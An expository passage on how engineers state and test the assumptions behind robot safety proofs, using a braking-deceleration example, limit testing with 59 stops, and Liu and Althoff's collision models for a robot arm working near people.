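For robots, the critics are right that no list of omissions can be shown to be complete. An engineer who has added voltage, heat, friction and wear may still have missed a loose wire. But a proof doesn't always need a complete list. The assumption that the robot decelerates by at least 7.2 m/s² covers every cause of weak braking, known or unknown, because it concerns the resulting deceleration. This works when the result is one measurable quantity, as it is in braking. Stating such an assumption is much harder for a walking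 robot on rough ground, and harder still for an AI system whose effects depend on what people do with its answers.

### Testing the number that the proof needs

A test at the hardware's limits checks whether the robot can brake as hard as the proof assumes. The engineer loads the robot with its heaviest permitted payload, runs the battery down to 42 volts, warms the motors to 10 °C below shutdown, fits the most worn gearbox available and makes the robot stop from 4 m/s. As with rollouts, if the robot reaches the assumed deceleration in 59 out of 59 stops, the engineer can be 95% confident that it will fall short in fewer than 5% of stops under those conditions.

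Liu and Althoff used physical tests in a safety proof for a robot arm that shares a workspace with people. They recorded real collisions and chose models whose predicted range of outcomes contained the measurements. While it runs, the robot uses these models to check that it can always carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre that keeps impact forces on a human hand within limits. A measurement outside a model's range shows that the model is too narrow, but a model that contains every measurement may still not cover a collision unlike those recorded.

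In the stopping example, the proof covers every position of the wall and every moment at which the robot might see it, so the tests need to establish only the deceleration and the delay. If one stop reaches only 6.9 m/s², the engineer can keep the proof, lower the assumed deceleration to 6.5 m/s² and the top speed to 3.8 m/s, and repeat the tests.
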